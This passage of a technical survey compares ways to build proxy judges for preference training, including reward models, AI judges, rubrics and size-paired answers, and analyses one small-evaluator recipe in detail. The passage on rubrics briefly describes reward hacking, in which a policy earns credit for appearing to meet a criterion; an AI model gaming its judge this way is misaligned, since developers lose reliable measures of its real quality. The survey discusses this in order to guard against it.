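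Zhu and colleagues give a numerical example that meets the conditions. Each prompt is a point with five coordinates, there are three possible answers, and the response pattern depends on a single number computed from the prompt, so $D$ is 1. The proxy has the same preferences as the expert, but they are weaker, and the differences between its log-probabilities are one-fifth as large. When the expert's policy gives the three answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the proxy's gives about 44%, 31% and 25%. The adapter only needs to learn to multiply the differences by five, which should take few expert labels.

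In the paper's medical example, two patients, both students in their twenties, have morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. The student doctor is wrong about both patients but correctly groups them together, so a few labels from the experienced doctor can correct the advice for every patient in the group.

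Crowd workers with no medical training fail the main condition. Suppose they prefer the same advice for a headache on waking and a headache in the afternoon. The adapter then receives the same input for both prompts, so it cannot give them different answers, however many labels the expert provides. Before buying much proxy data, a developer could check for this by showing the expert some prompts for which the proxy prefers the same answer and asking whether they need different ones.

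These conditions are more useful for choosing a proxy than for predicting how much it will save. Both bounds give a sufficient number of expert pairs, so comparing them does not prove that learning without the proxy requires billions. The analysis also assumes that the first stage recovers its parts of the network perfectly, which is only approximately true even with a great deal of proxy data. And a real AI judge is unlikely to meet the main condition exactly on every prompt.

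There is some experimental evidence that a flawed proxy can save expert labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preference labels to correct handwritten reward functions for simulated control tasks. This took fewer labels than learning a reward function from scratch. After two corrections, the method did substantially better than every alternative in all the tasks except traffic control, where it equalled standard training from human feedback. It worked well even in a glucose-monitoring task where the handwritten reward penalised the policies that were best for patients because they cost more. A language model's flaws as a judge are probably harder to find and fix than those of a handwritten reward function, so using one as the proxy could save fewer labels.

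## Choosing the kind of proxy

A developer who decides to build a proxy has to choose what kind of judge it will be. Some kinds need tens of thousands of expert comparisons and others need none, and they fail on different sorts of answers. The table compares seven options. In the last, the developer uses no judge and assumes that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's.

| Kind of proxy | What the expert supplies | Cost of one judgement | Works well on | Typical failure |
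|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model | Thousands of comparisons or more | One pass through a small model | Answers like those in its training pairs | Unfamiliar answers |
| Public reward model | Nothing, apart from an audit set | One pass through a small model | General questions | Specialist standards, polished wrong answers |
| AI judge with principles | A page of principles, perhaps some examples | A short text from a large model | Clear differences in quality | Needs specific to one prompt |
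| Reasoning judge | Nothing, or labels for fine-tuning | A long text | Maths, code and logic | Facts missing from the model |
| Rubric | Criteria or a reference answer for each prompt | One check per criterion, or one overall score | Content that an expert can list | Credit for content that isn't there |
| Policy as its own judge | Seed data | A short text from the policy | Questions the policy already handles well | Errors that policy and judge share |
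| Larger model over smaller | Nothing | None, beyond writing the two answers | General ability | Irrelevant differences between the two models |

### Training a new reward model

A reward model takes little compute to run because it scores an answer in a single pass, without generating text. But training a general-purpose one takes many labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) trained reward models on comparisons, using a large language model as the expert. It took about 40,000 well-chosen comparisons to match a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset of about 60,000. At the $10 per comparison assumed earlier for a physician, 40,000 comparisons would cost $400,000. A reward model for one narrow type of question should need fewer.

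The source of the labels determines what the model is good at. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets. One dataset contained 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The reward model trained on it predicted other Arena votes with 69% accuracy, better than any of the other reward models. Its accuracy was only 60% on JudgeBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct and guessing would give 50%. Pooling all the datasets produced a slightly worse reward model than using the best single dataset.

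Labeling conditions also matter. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which may be noise because the batches of data in the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. When the same annotators had search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines for each type of task, their labels raised the score by 3.2 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy fewer labels and give the expert more time and better tools for each.

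### Using a public reward model

Many developers can avoid most of this expense by downloading a reward model. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, show how much work can go into one. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million of them, as follows:

1. Annotators labelled a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol.
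2. A group of language models labelled many more. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs with the human labels attached.
3. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair that the model got wrong, they fetched eight similar unlabelled pairs for the next round. A pair that it got right with 90% confidence brought in only one.
4. After eight rounds, this reward model and another trained only on human-verified pairs filtered the remaining tens of millions, with some help from the language models and none from people.

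Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people filtered it.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. It agreed with human choices on 81% of the team's unpublished test pairs, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. The developers were testing their own product, but its lead over GPT-4o on the public benchmarks is large.

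A better reward model also produced a better policy. Liu and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to imitate good answers, which averaged 33.2 across four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 40.9. An older Skywork reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6, despite having scored 93% on RewardBench, once the standard test of reward models. The older model did improve Qwen2.5 7B, so the damage also depended on the policy. A high score on a well-known benchmark is therefore weak grounds for choosing a public reward model.

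Combining several public reward models may not help much, because they are often built from similar models or data. Sixteen of the top 20 on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. When Liu and colleagues used two older reward models together to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse, people agreed with 71% of the labels kept and 60% of the reversals. The better of the two models did slightly better alone than the pair did. With the reward model trained only on the project's human-verified pairs, people agreed with 84% of the labels kept and 88% of the reversals.

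A public reward model can also check labels that a developer already has. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the reward model FsfairX over four open datasets and found that its preferences matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. They interpret this mainly as a sign of bad labels. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, FsfairX predicted just 63% of Chatbot Arena votes, so many of the mismatches could be the model's errors. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering on this signal alone was not enough, so they combined it with ratings of prompt quality and the type of task. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best existing one, and policies trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

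### AI judges and reasoning judges

A developer can use an AI judge before collecting any expert labels. The developer writes down some principles, such as that accuracy matters more than style, and a large model applies them to each answer or pair. But the model may interpret the principles differently from the expert. Liu and colleagues found that, on pairs people had already verified, language models alone matched the human label 75% of the time for objective questions and 63% for subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt, agreement rose to 93% and 84%.

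People working without AI tools reached only 81% and 76% on the same test. The AI judges were not necessarily better than people, because the correct labels came from people who had used such tools. But the experiment suggests that a few hundred expert labels, which may be too few to train a reward model, can still be useful if a judge looks up the most similar ones for each decision.

A reasoning judge works through the problem before it gives a verdict. Some are general reasoning models that a developer only has to prompt, while others, such as J1 and RM-R1, were trained specifically as judges. The small evaluator that Chen and colleagues trained on about 1,500 expert scores also writes a justification first, though a much shorter one.

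The JudgeBench results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* show where the extra writing helps. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly by GPT-4o, by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at two effort levels, and by the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.6 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
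| Reasoning | 54.1 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| Maths | 75.0 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Coding | 59.5 | 83.3 | 100 | 78.6 |

More thinking effort added 20 points on reasoning but fewer than five on knowledge. A model can check a proof by working through it, but if it has never learned a drug's side effects, thinking for longer won't supply them. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better in all subjects, but the difference between subjects is likely to remain. This matters for medicine and law, where many judgements depend on specialist facts.

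The extra writing also costs money, and returns can diminish quickly. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts from the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 raised its accuracy on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers from 72.9% to 73.7%, at 32 times the cost of a single verdict.

### Rubrics

For each prompt, an expert writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, before any answers exist. An AI judge then checks every answer against the list. The criteria don't change during training, so the judge can use one rubric to score thousands of answers to the same prompt, but the expert has to write a new rubric for each new prompt.

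Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Suppose a patient reports headaches on waking. The rubric might require the answer to recommend an examination (essential), avoid blaming stress without evidence (pitfall), explain why the timing matters (important) and suggest keeping a diary (optional). An answer that meets every criterion except the explanation scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

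Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Criteria written for each prompt also worked better than general ones used for every prompt, such as "the answer should be concise and correct". The second result is also a reason to doubt that a page of principles is enough for an AI judge in a specialist field.

One of their experiments separates the value of the rubric from that of the expert's knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

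| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| AI judge alone | 23.9% |
| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added almost 8 points, and so did giving it a rubric with no expert content. Giving it both added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so an expert may only need to write one good answer per prompt, which a model could then turn into a checklist.

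The test favours rubrics, because HealthBench also grades answers against a list of criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the results, so the policy could have gained points by learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids both problems, the relative gain over an AI judge alone was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

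*Autorubric* (2026) tested the approach with far fewer prompts. It used 402, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80% of them. The average score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became a third shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. But the researchers also used those remaining prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably exaggerates the gain. The training score also began to fall after the third pass through the data.

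Reference answers are also expensive. If a physician charges $50 per answer, covering 400 prompts costs $20,000 and covering 3,500 costs $175,000. The expense is easier to justify when the policy will train on those prompts many times.

Model-written rubrics also differ from human-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by a 14-billion-parameter model shared little wording with human-written ones, and that the match improved when the model was shown rubrics for similar questions. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 training examples with human-revised versions and found the revised ones generally stricter. Scores from the two sets differed by about 0.115 on average. Scores from rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote on separate attempts differed by about as much, so some of that gap may be random variation. To reduce reliance on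 any one model, *ConRub-Med* (2026) has several models write medical rubrics independently and looks for criteria on which they agree.

A good rubric still needs a reliable judge to apply it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a failure called vacuous credit, in which the judge gives a high score for a criterion although the answer doesn't contain the required information or action. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because it rewards the policy as much for appearing to meet a criterion as for meeting it. An obvious safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage that earns the credit, and give no credit if it can't find such a passage.

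Rubrics suit medical advice because much of its quality depends on whether an answer includes particular facts. They may suit other expert work less well, such as the legal writing in *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers' comparisons were far more informative than their rubric scores. Where a program can check the final answer, a rubric is best used to supplement that check. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones has worked better than using either alone.

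### The policy as its own judge

The cheapest judge would be the policy itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model writes answers, scores them and trains on the resulting preference pairs. If its judgement improves along with its writing, each round should provide better labels than the last.

Chen and colleagues point out that this method relied on Llama 2 70B, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to train. A version of the same large model also wrote new prompts, which they argue should count towards the query budget. When they adapted the method, they had GPT score the seed data and trained a separate evaluator on those scores. Their experiment therefore tested the choice of training data and provides no evidence that a small model can judge itself.

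A related test by Liu and colleagues suggests that improvement without an expert soon levels off. They repeated their eight rounds of data filtering but let only language models and the latest reward model make the decisions. The reward model's average score rose from 71.0 to 74.2, compared with 79.0 when people took part. A policy judging itself would lack even the help that outside models gave in this test.

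A policy that scores its own answers is also likely to miss its own mistakes. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug and then give that recommendation a high score. Self-judgement is therefore a poor choice where the policy lacks the expert's knowledge, and a better one where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with many puzzles.

### Pairing a larger model with a smaller one

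A model can learn from preference pairs that nobody has judged. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and labelled them all as better than answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on these pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which had answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0.

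The 3-billion-parameter model was roughly as good as the policy overall, so the policy had little to gain by imitating it. The policy learned from the difference between the two answers, which Geng and colleagues call the delta. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9, no improvement.

They prove that this can work in a simplified setting, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the ideal direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of that angle for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the policy. Training moves the policy along the difference between the two teachers, and can improve it when

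$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the policy's own errors. Suppose the teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3 and the policy is already at 0.8. The left side is 0.072, so the policy can improve as long as $s$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, which makes $s$ close to zero. Any error that the two teachers share equally cancels out.

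Training can exaggerate any consistent difference between the two answers, whether or not it matters. Geng and colleagues took a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It began to write 81. If the larger model's medical answers are more accurate but also longer and more confident, the policy may learn all three traits.

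The gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers also has to be large enough. The benefit grew with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

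Melikidze and colleagues tested the idea independently by treating Qwen 3 32B's answers as preferred over Qwen 3 0.6B's. DPO training on these pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 13.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs that an AI judge had labelled. Much of that lead came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. On the other three, the unjudged pairs still did better, with an average gain of 7.7 points against 3.6.

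The same pairs were bad for training a reward model, raising its score on RewardBench 2 by only 10 points, compared with 28 for the random pairs. They also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, although Geng and colleagues had reported success with SimPO using other models. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models. So pairing by size can replace a proxy in DPO training, but it isn't a good way to build one.

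Developers of open models have adopted the method anyway. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used it, while the earlier Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used preference data that AI judges had scored or ranked. Most frontier model developers do not disclose their preference pairs, so the open models may not be typical.

Most of the benchmarks test general abilities such as maths, coding and following instructions, where larger models tend to be better. The results therefore don't show that model size can substitute for a specialist's preferences. For example, a larger model is not necessarily better at predicting how a particular hospital wants its patients advised.

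### Common biases and their remedies

Reward models and AI judges can both favour a well-presented answer over a correct one. RM-Bench measures this with pairs of answers that differ in a small but important detail. The two answers have similar style on the normal level, but the wrong one is better presented on the hard level. The accuracy of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fell from 80% on the normal level to 54% on the hard one. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 72% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The new 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell only from 95% to 86.5%, so better training data can remove much of this bias. *Judging the Judges* found a similar fault in AI judges, which preferred answers with markdown.

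A preference for longer answers is a particularly common form of the problem. One remedy is to include training pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The preference is not always an error, since a longer answer may contain more that the expert values. The bias can be measured by comparing how often the judge and the expert choose the longer answer on the same pairs. If the judge chooses it 70% of the time and the expert 55%, the bias is 15 percentage points.

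AI judges that compare two answers may also favour whichever comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the new policy's answer always comes first, the policy appears to win by 20 points when it is no better. Randomising the order, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the average fair but leaves noise in the individual labels. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding those with conflicting verdicts removes much of that noise, but doubles the number of judge calls. Reward models score each answer separately, so they don't have this problem.

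A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Using judges from several developers can help if their errors differ. It is safer to test the policy with a different judge from the one used to train it, and safest to test it with the expert.

### Which kind to choose

The cheapest first step is to buy about 200 expert comparisons and measure how often a public reward model and an AI judge agree with them. At 75% agreement, the sampling error is about 6 points either way, which is small enough to rule out a bad judge but too large to separate two similar ones. The developer should look at agreement on each type of question as well as the average. If one of these ready-made judges does well, it may be enough, and the expert can spend the remaining time checking it.

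If no ready-made judge is good enough, the choice of proxy next depends on whether the expert can say in advance what a good answer contains. When the expert can, as with much medical and technical advice, reference answers turned into rubrics are probably the best use of a few hundred to a few thousand hours of an expert's time. The rubrics also make up for some of the gaps in the base model's knowledge, because the judge only has to find the required facts in the answer.

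Where quality is hard to put into words, as with legal drafting or tone, comparisons are the better thing to buy. With a few hundred, a developer can put the ones most similar to the case being judged in an AI judge's prompt. One or two thousand are enough to train a small evaluator. With tens of thousands, it makes sense to train a reward model, preferably starting from a good public one. Few developers will collect that many from physicians at $10 each, but many could from crowd workers.

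The more competent the base model is, the less expert input the developer needs. If the model can solve the problems given enough time, as in much of maths and coding, a reasoning judge may need no expert labels beyond an audit set. If it lacks the relevant facts, neither longer reasoning nor self-judgement will supply them, so the developer has to provide them through reference answers or labels. Pairing by model size makes most sense when the developer has no budget for experts, wants to improve general ability, and is training with DPO.

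## Training a small evaluator on the model's own outputs

Chen and colleagues appear to have published the first explicit recipe for building a proxy on a small query budget. They used Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model already dated when their paper came out, so their benchmark scores mean little today. The procedure is less dated, and it covers every stage from seed data to trained policy. The paper reports enough detail for a reader to check most of its claims.

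### The six steps

The recipe needs a pretrained model, about 3,000 seed examples and a pool of prompts without answers. The seed examples came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations. The prompts came from Super-NaturalInstructions, which contains more than 1,600 language tasks, and GPT served as the expert.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate the better answers in the seed data. This produces the starting policy.
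2. Have the starting policy write four answers to each prompt in the pool. The largest pool had 16,800 prompts, which makes 67,200 answers.
3. Select a small share of these answers and have GPT write a justification and a score from 0 to 5 for each.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained model on GPT's evaluations. This is the evaluator, which also writes a justification before its score.
5. Have the evaluator score each remaining answer three times, and average the three scores.
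6. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

The evaluator has 7 billion parameters, the same as the policy, so it is small only compared with GPT. Averaging three scores cancels some of its random errors and breaks ties, which would otherwise be common among four answers scored on a six-point scale. Chen and colleagues discarded answers for which the evaluator wrote nothing usable, so the 16,800 prompts gave about 15,000 pairs.

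In each query here, the expert scores one answer. The query budgets include 200 or 300 scores for validation. For example, a budget of 1,700 covers 1,500 scores for training and 200 for choosing the best version of the evaluator.

### Why seed data makes a poor training set for a judge

If GPT scored the prompts and answers already in the seed data and the evaluator were trained on those scores, the evaluator would learn from human answers to one set of prompts but have to score a language model's answers to a different set. It could easily misjudge mistakes that people rarely make.

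The other problem is that nearly all the seed answers are good, because people collect such data to show a model how to answer well. Suppose 90% of them deserve a 4 or a 5. An evaluator that always writes "4" is within a point of the right score at least 90% of the time, but it cannot tell the best of four answers from the worst, which is its only job in step 6. Chen and colleagues addressed this by training on equal numbers of answers at each score, but that left them with only 200 of the 3,000 seed examples they had paid GPT to score, or about 33 for each score.

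Answers from the starting policy avoid both problems. The evaluator trains on the same kind of answer that it will later score. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 3,000 examples writes plenty of bad and mediocre answers as well as good ones, so the scores are more varied and all 1,500 are usable. A stronger policy may give less variety. If most of its answers deserve a 4 or a 5, their scores will be as lopsided as those in the seed data, and the developer will have to look for harder prompts.

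### Selecting answers that cover the pool

The simplest way to carry out step 3 is to pick answers at random. Chen and colleagues also tried *k-centre* selection, which tries to leave no item in the pool far from a labelled one. A function $f$ gives each item $x_i$ a position in a space of many dimensions, where similar texts should lie close together. For a pool $X$ and a budget of $n$ items, the set to label is

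$$S = \underset{S' \subset X,\ |S'| = n}{\arg\min}\ \max_{i \in X}\ \min_{j \in S'}\ \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j)\rVert$$

The inner minimum is the distance from an item to its nearest labelled neighbour. The maximum is the largest such distance in the pool, which is the radius of the labelled set. The best set has the smallest radius.

Finding that set exactly is impractical for a large pool, so Chen and colleagues used a greedy method. It starts with one item and keeps adding the item farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

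Suppose five answers lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the budget allows two queries. If the method starts at 0, it next picks 10, the farthest answer. The answer at 2 is then the farthest from any labelled answer, so the radius is 2. Labelling 1 and 9 would have given a radius of 1, so the greedy radius is twice the best possible, which is the most the guarantee allows. The greedy picks still cover both groups of answers, whereas two random picks would fall in the same group 40% of the time. With a third query, the greedy method adds the answer at 2, and the radius drops to 1.

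Coverage could matter for a pool like this one. If the prompts were spread evenly across 1,600 tasks, 1,500 random picks would leave about 40% of the tasks without a label. But k-centre selection favours unusual items, including garbled answers. It also doesn't account for the evaluator's uncertainty about each item, as other selection rules do.

Chen and colleagues tried two choices of $f$. One version, *coresetEFT*, computes an item's position from everything the evaluator reads (the prompt, the answer and the scoring instructions). The other, *coresetIFT*, uses only the prompt. All four answers to a prompt then share one position, so the method picks a second answer to a prompt only after it has covered every other prompt. This makes sense if what the evaluator can learn from an item depends more on the prompt than on the answer. Both versions take the position from the model's first hidden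 state, which comes early in its processing and may capture wording better than meaning.

### Results at four budgets

Chen and colleagues measured the policy before and after DPO on three tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the policy's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, the starting policy won 3.15% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it got 43.1% right with five solved examples in the prompt (5-shot) and 42.5% with none (0-shot).

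The table gives the change in percentage points with the full pool of prompts, with the standard deviation over nine runs in brackets. The nine runs are three DPO runs on each of three starting policies, which were fine-tuned with different random seeds.

| Budget | Selection | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU 5-shot | MMLU 0-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Random | +0.61 (0.53) | −0.83 (0.39) | +0.19 (0.34) |
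| 400 | coresetEFT | +0.54 (0.62) | −0.04 (0.36) | +0.31 (0.23) |
| 400 | coresetIFT | +0.70 (0.40) | −0.90 (0.62) | +0.02 (0.19) |
| 1,200 | Random | +1.42 (0.50) | +0.62 (0.56) | +0.35 (0.76) |
| 1,200 | coresetEFT | +0.99 (0.47) | +1.02 (0.77) | +0.88 (0.55) |
| 1,200 | coresetIFT | +0.85 (0.56) | +0.79 (0.46) | +0.35 (0.29) |
| 1,700 | Random | +1.18 (0.57) | +1.00 (0.25) | +0.10 (0.81) |
| 1,700 | coresetEFT | +1.24 (0.62) | +1.38 (0.26) | −0.07 (1.58) |
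| 1,700 | coresetIFT | +1.33 (0.56) | +1.26 (0.55) | +0.54 (0.53) |
| 4,800 | Random | +0.86 (0.77) | +1.20 (0.60) | −0.23 (1.73) |
| 4,800 | coresetEFT | +0.73 (0.76) | +1.54 (0.51) | +0.22 (1.08) |
| 4,800 | coresetIFT | +0.82 (0.50) | +1.54 (0.14) | +0.45 (0.45) |

With 1,200 or more queries, the policy gained about a point on AlpacaEval 2 and on 5-shot MMLU, and less on 0-shot MMLU. AlpacaEval 2 is the most relevant test because it measures preferences and its judge, like the expert, is a GPT model. The best result on it, a rise from 3.15% to 4.57%, is large in relative terms but amounts to only about 11 more wins on 805 questions. MMLU measures knowledge, so a gain on it is weak evidence that the evaluator learned GPT's preferences.

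Increasing the number of queries from 1,700 to 4,800 did not improve results on AlpacaEval 2. The gain fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points under all three selection methods, although the evaluator's accuracy on its validation set kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, but the fall is no larger than the spread, so it could also be chance.

The evidence that k-centre selection works better than random selection is weak. K-centre selection won seven of eight comparisons on 5-shot MMLU, but only five of eight on 0-shot MMLU and three of eight on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the differences are smaller than the spread across runs. There could still be a real effect, because an average of nine runs varies less than a single run. But the nine runs share three starting policies, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the variation on MMLU came from the starting policy. On 5-shot MMLU, k-centre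 selection helped only when the starting policy was good, and with the weakest of the three it did about as well as random selection or worse.

It is also unclear how k-centre selection helps when it does. It didn't reliably lower the evaluator's validation loss, but this may be partly an artefact of how the validation sets were chosen. Each was a random part of the same selected batch as the training set, and a more varied batch makes a harder test, so the losses aren't strictly comparable across selection methods.

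Chen and colleagues recommend coresetEFT for small budgets and coresetIFT for larger ones, but the gaps between the two are too small and uneven to support a firm rule. Still, picking 1,500 items from 67,200 takes about 100 million distance calculations, which is trivial compared with the work of writing the answers. A developer can reasonably try k-centre selection, but should not plan on buying fewer labels because of it.

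All three methods improved the policy most when its starting score was low. Chen and colleagues expected this, since the policy trains only on its own answers and gains no new knowledge from them. DPO makes the policy more likely to give the best answers it could already write. Some of the reported gain may therefore be recovery from an unlucky round of fine-tuning in step 1.

### How much the 1,700 queries saved

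Chen and colleagues obtained about 15,000 preference pairs from 1,700 GPT queries, each of which scored one answer. That is nearly nine pairs per query, although each pair requires four scores to find the best and worst of four answers. Without the evaluator, GPT would have had to score all 67,200 answers, which is about forty times as many queries.

A developer without an evaluator would probably use a method that needs fewer queries, such as having GPT choose between two answers to each prompt. Labeling 15,000 pairs this way would take 15,000 queries, which brings the evaluator's saving back to about ninefold. The policy might learn less from these pairs, because the two answers would usually be closer in quality than the best and worst of four.

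With a human expert, the saving could be smaller still if scoring takes longer than comparing, as it did for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Giving a score from 0 to 5 should be quicker than scoring with the lawyers' rubrics, but the evaluator also learns from a written justification for every score, and few physicians would want to write 1,700 justifications. A language model could draft them from the physician's scores, but it might give reasons that the physician didn't have.

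Chen and colleagues also used the 1,700 scores to label pairs directly, without an evaluator. The policy improved by less than 0.1 points, compared with more than 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 and 5-shot MMLU when they used the same scores to train an evaluator. They conclude that a developer with a small budget should use its queries to train a proxy rather than to label pairs.

The comparison probably exaggerates the proxy's advantage. Each pair requires two scores, so 1,700 scores make at most 850 pairs, or 425 if each pair is the best and worst of four. In the paper's DPO settings, each update uses 32 pairs, and training makes three passes over small datasets. The directly trained policy would have received at most about 80 updates, at a low learning rate, while the policy trained on 15,000 pairs received about 940. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training. A fairer test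 would equalise the number of updates and use the 1,700 direct-training queries for comparisons instead of scores, which would at least double the number of pairs.

Chen and colleagues also don't report results for a policy trained on GPT's own labels for the whole pool, so we can't tell how much quality the evaluator's labels lost compared with GPT's.

### Testing seed answers against the policy's own

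The table compares an evaluator trained on the balanced seed data with three evaluators trained on the starting policy's answers.

| Training set for the evaluator | Queries | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU 5-shot | MMLU 0-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seed answers, balanced | 3,000 | +0.84 | +0.02 | +0.66 |
| 200 on-policy answers, random | 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 | +0.19 |
| 1,500 on-policy answers, random | 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
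| 1,500 on-policy answers, coresetIFT | 1,700 | +1.33 | +1.26 | +0.54 |

The paper bases its claim for on-policy queries on the first and last rows. The comparison's caption names coresetEFT as the on-policy method, but the numbers match coresetIFT in the main results. The mix-up affects only 0-shot MMLU, where coresetIFT comes close to the seed data and coresetEFT loses 0.07 points, though with a very large spread.

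With 200 training examples each, the seed answers did better than the on-policy answers on all three tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the seed set was balanced and the on-policy set was not. But it suggests that on-policy answers are not much better per example, at least on these tests, and that their main advantage is that every score gets used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that seed data can be the better choice at a small budget if the developer already knows roughly how good each seed answer is. The developer could then pick a balanced set in advance, and the whole process would take 500 queries. OpenAssistant comes with ratings, so this may have been possible here.

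On-policy answers look like better training data for the evaluator when the policy is tested on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are less like the prompts in the pool. When the policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the evaluator trained on 200 seed answers lowered its score by 5.7 points, while the one trained on 200 on-policy answers raised it by 1.3. When the policy could reason first, the scores with the two evaluators differed by only a third of a point.

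Relying heavily on the proxy can also lower performance on some benchmarks, as happened with BBH. Chen and colleagues trained an evaluator on 1,500 scores, then kept it fixed while increasing the number of prompts it labelled. The policy improved steadily on AlpacaEval 2 and 5-shot MMLU, but its BBH scores declined. The policy had gained more than half a point on BBH when the pool was small and GPT had scored a larger share of it. They infer that the BBH gains came mainly from GPT's own scores, and the other gains from the evaluator's. Training the evaluator on a balanced subset of 200 on-policy answers reversed the trends on BBH without reasoning and on 5-shot MMLU, for reasons they could not identify. A developer who adds prompts because one benchmark keeps improving could therefore miss a decline on another, and should also test the policy on some tasks unlike those in the pool.

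### Self-play fine-tuning

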